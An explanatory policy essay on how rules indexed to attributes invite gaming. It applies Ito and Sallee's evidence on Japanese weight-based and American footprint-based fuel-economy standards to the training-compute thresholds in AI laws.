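# How indexing AI safety requirements to model attributes can backfire

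## What it means to tie a rule to an attribute

Attribute-based regulation sets a requirement that depends on some characteristic of a product or firm other than the one lawmakers want to change. Fuel-economy standards for cars are the usual example. Before 2011, the American standard required a carmaker's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon, whether the company sold small hatchbacks or large sedans. Japan's standard eases as the car gets heavier, so a two-tonne car can burn more fuel per kilometre than a one-tonne car and still comply. Both governments wanted to save fuel, but Japan's rule also lets a carmaker comply by adding weight to a car until the standard is loose enough for it to meet.

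Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, developed a theory of such rules and tested it on Japanese cars, where they found that makers had added weight. They call fuel economy the "targeted characteristic" and weight the "secondary attribute", here shortened to target and index. A rule's target is what it is meant to improve or limit, such as fuel use or the risk of catastrophe from AI. Its index, or attribute, determines whether the rule applies or how strict it is, such as a car's weight or the amount of computation used to train an AI model.

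The slope of a sliding-scale rule is how fast the requirement changes as the attribute changes, so a flat standard has a slope of zero. The United States has since adopted its own sliding scale for fuel economy, based on a car's footprint (the area of the rectangle between its four wheels). In 2012 the target was about 36 miles per gallon for a car the size of a Honda Fit and about 28 for a Chrysler 300. The Chrysler's footprint is 13 square feet larger, so each extra square foot lowered the requirement by roughly 0.6 miles per gallon.

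Many rules have notches, points at which a tiny change in the attribute brings a large change in duty. Japan's weight scale is a series of them, and Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas Notches*, collected many more from tax law. One was an American credit for retirement saving that gave a married couple with an income of $30,000 half of the first $2,000 they saved, and a couple with $30,001 only a fifth. One extra dollar of income could cost $600. Economists use "notch" only for a jump in level. Where only the slope changes, as between income-tax brackets, Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, calls the change a kink.

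Bunching is an unusual concentration of products or firms just on the favourable side of a notch, and researchers take it as a sign of manipulation. In theory, there should be nobody just past the notch, because anyone there would be better off on the favourable side. In practice, Kleven and Waseem, whose work on Pakistani income tax Slemrod describes, found bunching but also many wage earners who would have been better off with a slightly smaller salary. They attributed this to how hard it is for employees to adjust. So the absence of bunching is weak evidence that nobody wanted to move to the favourable side. Detecting bunching also requires many observations. Buyers in Japan choose among more than a thousand vehicle configurations a year, while very few companies train AI models anywhere near the thresholds in AI laws.

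Those thresholds are notches too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whatever exceeds it under more scrutiny. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations of training computation, and American lawmakers have generally favoured 10^26. California, New York and Illinois now all have laws on the most powerful models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. What firms could do about such a number depends on what goes into it.

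### How an AI model is made and run

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training adjusts these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and often of images and other data, while the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as the stage at which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out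 a job. A single answer takes far less computation than training, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference can use more computation than training over the model's life, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

Engineers count this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them one small piece of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, regardless of speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A little over ten thousand of those chips, running at their rated speed, would take a year to reach 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times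 the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### Why legislators index at all

Regulators use an index, even one this open to manipulation, partly because it spares small actors. For example, American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties. Training compute can spare small AI developers in the same way, because it rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices, the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and that for a run of 10^25 costs a tenth as much, so a university laboratory will not cross either threshold by accident.

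Indexing also evens out the cost of compliance, which is the main argument for it in fuel economy. A flat standard would force a much larger improvement on a Honda Accord with a 3.5-litre engine than on a smaller Volkswagen Jetta, at a much higher cost for each gallon saved. A standard that eases with size demands about the same improvement from both. American refrigerator standards follow the same logic, with allowances for the position of the freezer and for an ice dispenser in the door. Ito and Sallee partly accept this argument, but they write that if carmakers can sell one another credits for beating the standard, that trade evens out costs on its own and the attribute adds only distortion. The American scheme has had both trading and a sliding scale since 2012, so there is probably another reason for the scale as well. Ito and Sallee mention the suspicion that the footprint scale was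 meant to favour Detroit's carmakers, and that Europe's rule was meant to favour German ones, whose cars are relatively large.

The most important advantage for AI is timing. A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, but it can test the model's capabilities only once the model exists and count users only after release. Some duties, such as protecting a model from theft during training, must begin early, so they need an index whose value the developer already knows. An outsider should also be able to check the index. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites as a warning an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which invites widespread non-compliance. Compute is easier to check, at least in principle, because cloud providers already meter chip-hours for billing.

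Tax law illustrates another reason to tie a rule to an attribute. New products keep arriving and no statute can list them all, so legislators sort goods by characteristics that an official can see, as Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2015) observe in *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation*.

This convenience makes the rule less accurate. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, explain that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, the error with its abilities, and its abilities with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, and that closer tests of the models it catches should determine which precautions to require.

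### Which way firms push

Under a fuel-economy standard that loosens as weight rises, carmakers have reason to make cars heavier. Most AI laws create the opposite incentive. A higher value of the attribute triggers a duty, so developers have reason to shrink the number, split it or under-report it. An AI threshold therefore resembles an exemption for small firms more closely than a footprint standard. Ito and Sallee group the two kinds of rule together, since the American clean-air and family-leave laws, like the car standards they study, make the duty depend on size. But anyone looking for evasion of most AI laws should look for models or companies that stay suspiciously small, rather than for the kind of added weight seen in Japanese cars.

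There is some evidence that businesses shrink to stay under a limit. Sneeringer and Key, in a study cited by Ito and Sallee, found that livestock farmers cut the size of their operations to qualify for milder federal rules. Owners can also stay under a limit by splitting a property. In Jerusalem in 2010, owners of flats over 120 square metres in one zone paid a higher rate of property tax on the whole area, a jump of almost 1,700 shekels a year at the limit. Slemrod repeats a story, which he calls anecdotal, that some people buy two adjoining flats below the limit and knock out the wall between them, while still owning two small homes on paper.

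Designers can also shape a product to fit the more favorable category. After Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, a three-wheeled "motorcycle" appeared with benches for up to eight passengers. After Chile put a much higher tax on cars than on panel trucks, buyers could soon get a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

AI developers would have some room to under-report training compute because the industry has no agreed standard for measuring it. Many estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the European definition also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that companies may find "creative ways" to do the accounting. It also raises the concern that developers will structure their work to fall below a threshold or outsource part of it.

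The effect of the rule depends on the direction of the incentive and on whether changing the attribute also changes the target. Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel, so when a carmaker responds to the sliding scale by adding weight, fuel use gets worse. With a compute threshold, a developer who responds by training with less compute will, other things equal, end up with a weaker and probably less dangerous model. This is the core of Heim and Koessler's case that compute is hard to game, because a developer with a given architecture and training method cannot cut compute and keep the same capability. The argument is good, but it depends on the architecture and method staying fixed. The threshold works less well to the extent that developers can change the method and get the same capability with fewer of the operations that count.

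### Gaming and drift

Gaming means changing or re-measuring the attribute to get a lighter obligation without serving the target. The Jerusalem flats are an example. A company that trains a smaller, weaker model to avoid the paperwork is not gaming under this definition. Drift means that the link between the index and the target weakens over time without anyone trying to avoid the rule.

In AI, the link between compute and capability drifts quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that better training methods have the same effect as doubling everyone's compute budget about every nine months. More and more capable models therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold, which Heim and Koessler call "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts". Chips also get cheaper, with a dollar buying twice as many operations roughly every two years, so a threshold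 that once covered only the largest firms starts to cover smaller ones that legislators meant to spare. Drift can also make the way people measure compute less useful. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later refinement usually took about 1% as much compute. By February 2026 the International AI Safety Report had found that improvements came increasingly from refinement after pretraining, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*, so a count of pretraining alone now misses more of what makes a model capable.

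A regulator can counter gaming by tightening definitions, requiring outside checks, or treating related models as one. These measures don't help with drift, which calls for moving the threshold or changing the index. It can be hard to tell which problem is present, because a technique that saves computation also saves money, and a developer may welcome both the savings and the escape from the rule. Bunching just below the threshold helps to identify gaming, since drift gives nobody a reason to stop there. It also helps to see whether the bunching moves when a government moves the threshold, as it did with cars in Japan.

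### When a response does harm

Firms respond to every rule, and some of their responses are harmless. A harmful response may change the measured attribute without improving safety, make safety worse, or shift activity to where nobody is measuring.

A response that changes only the measured number leaves the product as it was but frees it from the duty. The harm is the lost duty plus the cost of avoiding it, such as the cost of building a wall between two flats. Regulators should probably expect this kind of response first. Slemrod argues that people respond to taxes most readily by changing the timing of a transaction, next by changing how they account for it, and least by changing what they do, although he admits that nobody has explained the pattern satisfactorily. When the top American tax rate on capital gains was about to rise from 20% to 28% in 1987, investors rushed to sell before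 the end of 1986. Japan's carmakers are an exception, since they changed the cars themselves, presumably because a car's weight is hard to misreport.

Adding weight is also the clear example of a response that worsens the problem a rule targets. The heavier cars burned more fuel, which the rule was meant to save, and were more dangerous to everyone outside them. In a hypothetical AI counterpart, the legal compute total would include the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to be harmless, and a developer just under the line could make room for other training by doing less harmlessness training. That training may use too few operations for this to tempt anyone, but a drafter can remove the temptation by leaving it out of the count.

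The hardest response to deal with is moving activity to where the regulator doesn't measure it, because the regulator's figures then improve. In another study that Ito and Sallee cite, Becker and Henderson looked at the American Clean Air Act, which restricts industry in counties with too much pollution and exempts small firms. They found no evidence that firms manipulated their size to escape the restrictions, but firms did locate in unregulated counties. Computing can move more easily than a factory, since developers use data centres remotely and the data centres can be located in countries with fewer rules.

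Developers can also shift activity from training to inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them attach duties to training and none to inference. A developer can let a smaller model compute for longer on each question, recovering some of the ability it gave up in training, without changing the model's official compute figure.

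## Japan's weight-based fuel-economy standards

Japan introduced fuel-economy standards in 1979 and has tied them to vehicle weight ever since. For years the requirement fell in steps as weight rose, so a carmaker knew how many kilograms it had to add to a car to reach an easier requirement. The transport ministry also publishes the weight of every model on sale, so economists can see where the models fall relative to the steps.

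For cars sold from 2001 to 2008, the standard was 16 km per litre at 1,260 kg and 13 at 1,270 kg. Adding 10 kg to a 1,260 kg car therefore lowered its requirement by almost a fifth, while adding 10 kg to a 1,100 kg car did not change its requirement, because the car stayed on the same step. A new schedule in 2009 had smaller drops between steps, and most steps were about 120 kg wide instead of 250.

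Officials set the target for each weight class by taking the most efficient conventional car already on sale in that class and requiring a percentage improvement on it. A carmaker complies if the average fuel economy of the cars it sells reaches the average of their targets, and it has to do so only in the target year (2010 for the old schedule, 2015 for the new one). It may use a surplus in one weight class to cover a shortfall in another, but it can't buy a surplus from a competitor.

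The legal penalty is small. A company that misses the later standards for 2030 can be publicly named and fined at most one million yen, about $9,300 at the time, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation's briefing *Japan 2030 Fuel Economy Standards* (2019). Ito and Sallee suggest two other reasons for carmakers to care. Shoppers can see how a car compares with its standard, and carmakers have to deal with the same ministries for decades. From 2009, a subsidy was also at stake.

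### How the rule becomes a subsidy on weight

Ito and Sallee write the rule as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is a car's fuel economy, a is its weight, and κ is a constant that sets the general level. The term σ(a) is the part that varies with weight. Its slope, σ′(a), is negative in Japan, because heavier cars face a lower requirement. The old American standard of 27.5 miles per gallon for every size of car was all κ, with a slope of zero.

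Without a rule, carmakers competing on price will add weight, in the form of a bigger body or more equipment, until one more kilogram would cost more than buyers would pay for it. They will choose fuel economy the same way. If the government then imposes a standard that one of these cars would miss, anything that brings the car closer to compliance gains extra value. Ito and Sallee call this value the shadow price, λ, which is the amount the maker and buyer would together pay to have the requirement lowered by 1 km/l.

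Raising fuel economy by 1 km/l earns λ. Adding a kilogram also earns something, because it lowers the requirement by the size of the slope. At the new best design, the conditions are:

- value of a little more fuel economy − its cost = −λ
- value of a little more weight − its cost = λσ′(a)

Both right-hand sides are negative, so buyers end up with more fuel economy and more weight than they would have paid for. Economists call the gap between value and cost a wedge, and a subsidy creates the same kind of gap. The wedge for weight equals the wedge for fuel economy multiplied by −σ′(a), so a steeper standard creates a larger hidden subsidy for weight, and a flat standard creates none.

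The subsidy on fuel economy is the purpose of the rule, since burning less fuel benefits people who are not party to the sale. Ito and Sallee call that outside benefit φ. There is no outside benefit from weight in their basic model, so the subsidy on weight is pure waste, and they approximate the waste per car as

½ · ∂a/∂(sσ′) · (sσ′)²

Here s is the value of a credit for 1 km/l, sσ′ is the resulting subsidy per kilogram, and the derivative is the number of kilograms carmakers add per dollar of that subsidy. Only magnitudes matter here, so the signs can be ignored.

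In an example with invented numbers, if a credit is worth $100 per km/l and the slope is −0.01 km/l per kilogram, each added kilogram earns a $1 subsidy. If carmakers add 50 kg for each dollar of subsidy per kilogram, the car gains 50 kg. The first kilogram is almost worth its cost and the last falls short by the full dollar, so the average shortfall is 50 cents and the total loss is ½ × 50 × 1² = $25. If the government doubles the slope, the subsidy becomes $2 per kilogram, the car gains 100 kg, and the loss is ½ × 50 × 2² = $100.

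The invented slope is close to the real one. The old Japanese requirement fell from 16 km/l for the step starting at 1,020 kg to 7.8 km/l for the step starting at 2,020 kg, or about 0.008 km/l per kilogram. The formula also implies that tightening the standard increases the loss even if the slope stays the same, because a stricter standard raises the value of a credit. Doubling that value quadruples the loss, as doubling the slope does.

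### Whether any slope is worth having

Whether a flat standard saves fuel at the lowest cost depends on whether companies can trade compliance. Ito's plain-language account from December 2017, *What is the Optimum Policy Design for Fuel Economy Compliance*, gives the example of a flat standard of 20 km/l and two cars, one that already gets 19 km/l and one that gets only 10. The first must improve by 1 km/l and the second by 10, and the last few of those 10 will be very expensive. Society would save the same fuel more cheaply if each car made about half of the total improvement.

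Suppose the cost of improving a car rises with the square of the improvement, so that 1 km/l costs 1 unit and 10 km/l costs 100. The flat standard then costs 101. If both cars improve by 5.5 km/l instead, the total is about 60. Trade can produce this result if the better car goes to 24.5 km/l, which is 4.5 above the standard, and its maker sells the surplus to the maker of the other car, which stops at 15.5. Because everyone faces the same credit price, the last improvement costs each maker the same.

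This is why Ito and Sallee find that the best slope is zero when companies can trade credits. The government then sets a flat standard, strict enough that the credit price equals the external benefit φ.

Without trade, the government could try to copy the result by requiring 24.5 km/l of the first car and 15.5 of the second because the second is heavier. That works to the extent that weight predicts which cars are expensive to improve. It also gives the maker of the first car a reason to add weight. Ito and Sallee's formula for the best slope without trading balances these effects:

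best slope = cov(λ, a) ÷ φ(mean of ∂a/∂σ̂ − ā × mean of ∂a/∂κ)

The top is the covariance between weight and the cost of the last improvement, so it is large if heavy cars are the ones that struggle. The bottom measures how readily weight responds to the rule, with σ̂ standing for a constant slope and ā for average weight. For cars the top is positive and the bottom negative, so the best slope is downward, as in Japan. The more easily carmakers can change weight, the flatter it should be. (The formula can't be used as a recipe, since λ itself depends on the slope.)

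Even the best slope leaves heavy cars with higher compliance costs than light ones, because equalizing those costs would lead carmakers to add too much weight. Officials in Japan and the United States instead fit a line through the weights or sizes and the fuel economy of existing cars, which Ito and Sallee show would be right only if carmakers couldn't change the attribute.

For political reasons, policymakers may also be able to adjust only part of the rule. If the slope is fixed, the reward for fuel economy should be smaller than the full outside benefit, by about 17% on the Japanese estimates described below, because part of each dollar goes into weight. If the reward is fixed at too low a level, a slope could in theory compensate, but it would probably have to set a higher requirement for heavier cars. No actual fuel-economy rule that Ito and Sallee discuss does this.

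### Where the cars ended up

The average weight of Japanese models rose from 1,241 kg in 2001 to 1,477 kg in 2013, counting each version on sale once. That increase alone is weak evidence of the standards' effect, because buyers may have wanted bigger cars. The steps in the standards allow a sharper test, since a general taste for larger cars would not produce a cluster of models at exactly 1,520 kg.

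Ito and Sallee used the ministry's data on all new models sold from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the models into 10 kg bins, the finest measure in the data. From 2001 to 2008, the bin at each notch held more than twice as many models as the bins around it. The surplus appeared only in the first bin on the favourable side, so carmakers could evidently control weight to within about 10 kg. The Pakistani wage earners described in the previous section could not adjust their salaries nearly as precisely.

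When the notches changed in 2009, the clusters of cars moved from 1,270 kg and 1,520 kg to new notches such as 1,320 kg and 1,540 kg. The cluster at 1,770 kg, a notch on both schedules, persisted. This pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the regulation. A popular engine or platform might happen to produce many cars of one weight, but that wouldn't explain why clusters moved to a dozen new weights when the regulation changed.

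DieselNet's *Japan*, a timeline of the country's rules, dates the adoption of the 2015 targets to 2007, so carmakers could have started redesigning cars for the new steps before 2009. Early redesigns would have made the pile-ups at the old notches smaller.

### Estimating how many cars changed

To put a number on the response, Ito and Sallee needed to know what the weights would have looked like without the notches. Nobody can observe that, so they estimated it in stages:

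1. They counted the models in each 10 kg bin and fitted a smooth curve (a seventh-order polynomial) through the counts, with a separate term for each notch so that the crowds there would not pull the curve upwards.
2. They measured the surplus at each notch as the height of the real count above the curve.
3. They then corrected the curve. A car that moved up to 1,520 kg left an empty place at some lower weight, so a curve through the remaining cars is too low. They put the surplus cars back among the bins between the previous notch and this one, fitted the curve again, and repeated this until the answer stopped changing.
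4. They worked out the average weight gain from the distance between the notch and the places the cars had probably left.

At 1,520 kg there were about 390 entries (each one version of a car in one model year), compared with about 100 on the fitted curve. The surplus was 285 entries, with a standard error of 8, and the average weight gain was 115 kg. At 2,020 kg there were 8.5 times as many entries as on the curve. The data cover the whole market, so there is no sampling error, and the standard errors mainly reflect how well the curve fits.

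The method assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the rule, which seems reasonable, particularly because the pile-ups moved. It also assumes that every extra car at a notch came from a lower weight, since a carmaker gains nothing by making a heavier car lighter to return it to the notch. Finally, it assumes that no car moved up more than one step. Ito and Sallee made this last assumption to be cautious, but their later data on individual models suggest that some cars did move up two, so the estimated weight gain is probably too low.

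More awkwardly, the data have no obvious gaps just below the notches. Many cars stayed at weights such as 1,510 kg, where another 10 kg would have qualified them for an easier requirement. This may be because the standard applies to a company's average, so a maker that already meets it has no use for a lower requirement on one more model. Ito and Sallee take the absence of gaps as a sign that the surplus came from all along the step. They got similar results when they assumed that it came evenly from every bin.

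Ito and Sallee's article, published in 2018, keeps the main findings of the drafts. According to UChicago News' *Size based standards incentivize automakers increase size cars study finds*, automakers made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier by an average of 110 kg, roughly a tenth of the weight of most of these cars.

Both numbers come from the older, coarser steps. In the September 2014 working paper, the surpluses at all the notches from 2001 to 2008 total about 1,040 of 10,500 entries, which gives the 10%. The same sum for 2009 to 2013 gives only about 6%, and the average gains at most notches are 50 to 70 kg. Part of the fall in the average comes from the method, under which a car can't gain more than the width of one step. But smaller drops in the requirement also give carmakers less reason to add weight, and many models had not yet come up for redesign by 2013.

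The 110 kg estimate compares Japan's rule with a flat standard that puts the same pressure on fuel economy, not with having no rule. Carmakers might respond to a flat standard by making cars lighter, since lighter cars burn less fuel, and the estimate excludes any such weight reduction.

### The cost in road deaths

Ito and Sallee count only the danger a heavier car poses to others, because its buyers pay for the protection it gives the people inside. They start from Anderson and Auffhammer's study of American crashes, which found that another 1,000 pounds (454 kg) raises a car's chance of being associated with a death by 0.09 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.19%.

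The extra 110 kg (242 pounds) raises the chance by about 0.02 percentage points. At $9.3 million per life, a value from a study that covered Japan, the cost is about $2,000 for each car that gained weight. Japan buys around five million new cars a year. If the rule made a tenth of them heavier, the cost would be about $1 billion a year, and each year's new cars would be associated with roughly a hundred additional deaths over their lifetimes. For comparison, about 6,000 people died on Japanese roads each year at the time.

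Ito and Sallee call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it has changed between versions. In a February 2014 draft, they put the loss at $1,500 a car and $700 million a year, while in 2017 Ito put it at about 100 billion yen a year. The risk figure also comes from traffic in another country.

The total may be too low because the 10% is a share of models, and the calculation treats it as a share of sales. Nakamura and Nakayama, who studied Japan's tax breaks for efficient cars using monthly data from 2005 to 2021, found that the relative market share of cars adjusted to pass a weight threshold rose by 31%. If such cars sell better than others, they make up more than a tenth of the cars on the road. They attribute the extra sales to compliance with the rule, not to real gains in fuel efficiency.

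### The 2009 subsidy

In 2009 the Japanese government added a subsidy of about $1,000 for buyers of models that met the 2015 standard early, or $700 for kei-cars, Japan's category of very small cars with engines under 0.66 litres. Models that beat the standard by 10% or 20% also had lower registration fees. Each model had to qualify on its own, with no averaging across a company's range.

Ito and Sallee call this a double notch, because a car could qualify by improving its fuel economy, adding weight, or both. For example, a hypothetical 1,500 kg car that gets 13.0 km/l would fall short of the new standard, which was 14.4 km/l at that weight and 13.2 km/l from 1,540 kg. The maker could earn the subsidy by improving fuel economy by 1.4 km/l, or by adding 40 kg and improving it by only 0.2 km/l.

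They matched 675 models on sale in both 2008 and 2012 and traced how each changed. Most models that gained the subsidy landed just above the threshold for it, and those that started close to the threshold were the most likely to cross it. Apart from the kei-cars, most became both heavier and more efficient. Models that did not gain the subsidy generally changed much less, although some of them also moved up to a weight notch, presumably to help the company's average.

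Kei-cars are a useful comparison because the schedule is almost flat across their weights, so adding weight would have gained their makers little. Most of the kei-cars that qualified improved their fuel economy and lost a little weight. The government offered a similar subsidy for kei-cars in the same years, but weight went up only where the requirement sloped. The comparison isn't perfect because, as Ito and Sallee acknowledge, people who buy kei-cars may care more about fuel economy than other buyers.

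Ito and Sallee also use these changes to estimate the cost of each route. They assume that the cost of altering a car rises with the square of the change, both in weight and in litres burned per 100 km, and that each maker either chose the cheapest route to the subsidy or decided that none was worth the money. They estimate that changing a car's weight by 100 kg costs about $1,600, and that saving one litre per 100 km costs about $1,500. These figures are the combined loss to makers and buyers, compared with the design they would have chosen freely.

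On these estimates, making the imaginary car above qualify would cost about $840 through fuel economy alone and under $300 with the extra 40 kg. The subsidy would cover either cost, but a maker trying to spend less would add the weight and forgo most of the fuel saving.

The dollar estimates are uncertain. They roughly double when Ito and Sallee account for the company-wide standard, which was pushing carmakers in the same direction. But the ratio of the cost of changing weight to the cost of saving fuel hardly changes, and their comparison of different rules depends mostly on that ratio.

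### Three ways to save the same fuel

With these costs, Ito and Sallee simulated three rules that would each cut average fuel consumption by the same amount, 0.76 litres per 100 km, or about a tenth. One is Japan's weight-based schedule, one is a flat standard that every car has to meet, and one is a flat standard with trading. The results from the September 2014 working paper were:

| Rule | Average added weight | Cost per car | Cost compared with the weight-based rule |
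|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based, no trading | 33 kg | $1,843 | 1.00 |
| Flat, no trading | none | $3,590 | 1.95 |
| Flat, with trading | none | $731 | 0.40 |

Under a flat standard without trading, many cars already comply, while inefficient ones need enormous improvements. The weight-based standard spreads the effort much better and costs about half as much, but nearly 30% of its cost comes from added weight, which saves no fuel. A flat standard with trading avoids that expense and spreads the effort evenly, so it is by far the cheapest of the three.

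When the simulation accounts for the company-wide standard, all three costs roughly double and their order stays the same. According to UChicago News, the published article found the weight-based rule twice as costly as a flat standard with trading, down from two and a half to three times as costly in the 2014 draft.

Japan's rule is therefore defensible for a country that doesn't let carmakers trade, at least compared with a flat requirement for every car. But the simulation overstates the benefit of the weight-based rule because it applies each standard car by car. The real Japanese standard applies to a company's average, which already lets a carmaker improve the cars that are cheapest to improve. This averaging does part of what the slope is meant to do, so the slope is worth less in practice than in the table.

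The cost estimates assume that every model faces the same cost curve, no model leaves the market, and tastes stay the same between 2008 and 2012. Ito and Sallee call the analysis an illustration, not a full assessment of Japanese policy. Weight may be unusually easy to change, so a rule tied to some other characteristic could cause less distortion.

### Arguments for keeping a slope

Ito and Sallee's strongest result is that the slope should be zero when firms can trade. Kellogg (2019), in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, replies that a regulator has to set a standard before knowing how much demand there will be for large cars. If each additional tonne of carbon does roughly the same harm, a rule with some slope can always do better on average than a flat one, despite the distortion.

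This is a good point, but it doesn't justify the schedules that governments have adopted. Kellogg concludes that the best slope for fuel-economy standards is probably small compared with current policy. In an earlier paper that considered only uncertain petrol prices, Kellogg found that the distortions outweighed the benefit of flexibility, and that the best standard was not attribute-based.

The model also assumes perfect competition, but in most car markets a few large companies can charge well above cost. VoxChina's *Environmental Externalities, Product Attributes, and Market Power* notes that both Ito and Sallee's work and Kellogg's leave out this market power. If companies with market power offer too few or too many large cars, a weight-based slope could correct the mix or make it worse. Ito and Sallee accept this possibility but know of no government that designed its rule with it in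 mind.

Supporters also argue that a slope spreads new technology, because it stops carmakers from complying just by selling smaller cars. Spreading technology has some value if other companies can learn from one firm's new engine, though Ito and Sallee think a direct subsidy for the technology might achieve this more cheaply. Another argument, that larger cars are safer, holds only for the people inside them.

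Fairness to makers and buyers of large cars is probably the most important political reason for weight-based standards. They would pay far more under a flat standard and would complain about it. Ito replies that a policy meant to save fuel should make cars that use more fuel more expensive, and that an easier standard for large cars favours richer households, which tend to own them. He recommends that Japan consider a flat standard with tradable credits and rules to ensure that the credit market is competitive.

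### The curve that replaced the steps

Japan didn't take that advice when it issued its standards for 2030 in June 2019. It kept weight as the index but replaced the steps with a smooth curve, which ICCT gives as

fuel economy in km/l = −2.47 × 10⁻⁶ × M² − 8.52 × 10⁻⁴ × M + 30.65

where M is the car's weight in kilograms. Above 2,759 kg the requirement stops falling. The same standards cover electric cars for the first time, and they still include no credits between companies.

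Increasing a car's weight from 1,260 to 1,270 kg lowers its requirement by about 0.07 km/l on the curve, compared with 3 km/l on the old schedule. Carmakers no longer have a special reason to stop at a particular weight, but they are still rewarded for adding a lot of weight. Adding 100 kg to a 1,500 kg car lowers its requirement by about 0.8 km/l, the same rate as the average slope of the stepped schedule that applied from 2001 to 2008.

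In Ito and Sallee's model, a smooth curve encourages added weight in every car that the standard binds, whereas the steps affected only cars close enough to a notch to reach it. The curve should therefore produce smaller changes in more cars. Those changes will also be much harder to detect, because without notches there is no bunching to look for. To find out whether the 2030 standards made Japanese cars heavier, economists will have to separate a gradual shift in the whole range from everything else that makes cars heavier.

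## Size-based fuel-economy standards in the United States

American fuel-economy standards have followed a smooth curve since they began to depend on size, so economists studying them have had no steps like Japan's to analyze. Size is measured by footprint, which is wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) times track width (the distance between the left and right wheels). A car with a 106-inch wheelbase and a 60-inch track width has a footprint of about 44 square feet.

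The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, turns footprint into a target with a straight line:

fuel allowed in gallons per mile = c × footprint + d

The slope c is the extra fuel per mile allowed for each additional square foot, and d is a constant. The target in miles per gallon (mpg) is one divided by the result. The line is flat below a certain footprint and above another, so making a pickup larger doesn't lower its target if it is already past the upper limit. The agency fitted its curves to vehicles from model year 2008 and kept the same general shapes from 2012 until NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to overhaul the standards.

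As in Japan, each company has to meet its standard on average. The standard is the average of the fuel allowed for all the vehicles it sells. An imaginary company that sold equal numbers of Honda Fits, with a target of 36 mpg, and Chrysler 300s, with a target of 28, would have to average 31.5 mpg. If it sold three Chryslers for every Fit, its standard would drop to about 29.6, with no change to either car. So a company can loosen its standard by making its vehicles bigger or by selling a larger share of big ones.

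### Why regulators chose footprint

Under the old flat standard of 27.5 mpg, a company could most easily raise its average by building smaller, lighter cars. NHTSA believed this had put their occupants at greater risk in crashes, and it wanted a standard that did not reward making cars smaller.

A weight-based standard would have done that too, but it would also have weakened the incentive to use lighter materials. Under a rule like Japan's, a maker that replaces steel with aluminium faces a stricter requirement, which cancels part of the gain, whereas a footprint standard leaves the requirement unchanged. NHTSA's analysts also concluded that cutting weight while holding footprint constant does not increase the risk of death. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, describes this finding as a major reason for the agency's preference for footprint.

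The safety case for rewarding size is weaker than the case against rewarding weight, because larger vehicles endanger the people outside them, as Japan's heavier cars do. The estimates of weight's effect on deaths in NHTSA's 2025 proposal are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

ICCT's *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die*, a blog post by a former Honda employee who took part in the rulemaking, disputes the suspicion that the footprint scale was meant to favour Detroit. Every American carmaker asked for a weight-based standard, as did Toyota and Nissan, while Volkswagen warned that this would reduce the incentive to make vehicles lighter. NHTSA and the White House budget office chose footprint after more than two years of analysis and public comment, having also considered horsepower, towing capacity and interior volume. But the post concedes that the flat standard had favoured Detroit's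 foreign competitors, and that NHTSA started looking for an attribute mainly to help the American companies overcome this disadvantage. Detroit therefore benefited from an attribute-based standard, even though it did not get the attribute it had asked for.

*Evaluating New Policy Instruments of the Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards* (Kiso, 2017) shows the effect on individual makers. In 2001 General Motors and Honda both had to average 20.7 mpg for their light trucks. By 2014 General Motors, which sold larger trucks, had to average 24.4 mpg and Honda 28.1, and both beat their standards by one or two mpg. A common standard of 26 mpg would have been too strict for General Motors and would not have constrained Honda. This is the fairness argument for a slope, although the slope can equally be described as a penalty on the company with the more efficient trucks.

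Europe chose weight in 2009 with much less analysis, according to ICCT, because officials concluded that they had no data on size. The European Parliament voted in 2013 to offer footprint as an alternative from 2020, but the rules that took effect in 2020 still used weight.

### The easier curve for trucks

The American standards also index a vehicle's target to its class. NHTSA sets one footprint curve for passenger cars and an easier one for light trucks, which include pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles. Targets change gradually along each curve, but the boundary between the classes is a notch. If a carmaker gives a car all-wheel drive and meets a few other conditions, the car counts as a light truck and gets a lower target, even if its footprint stays the same.

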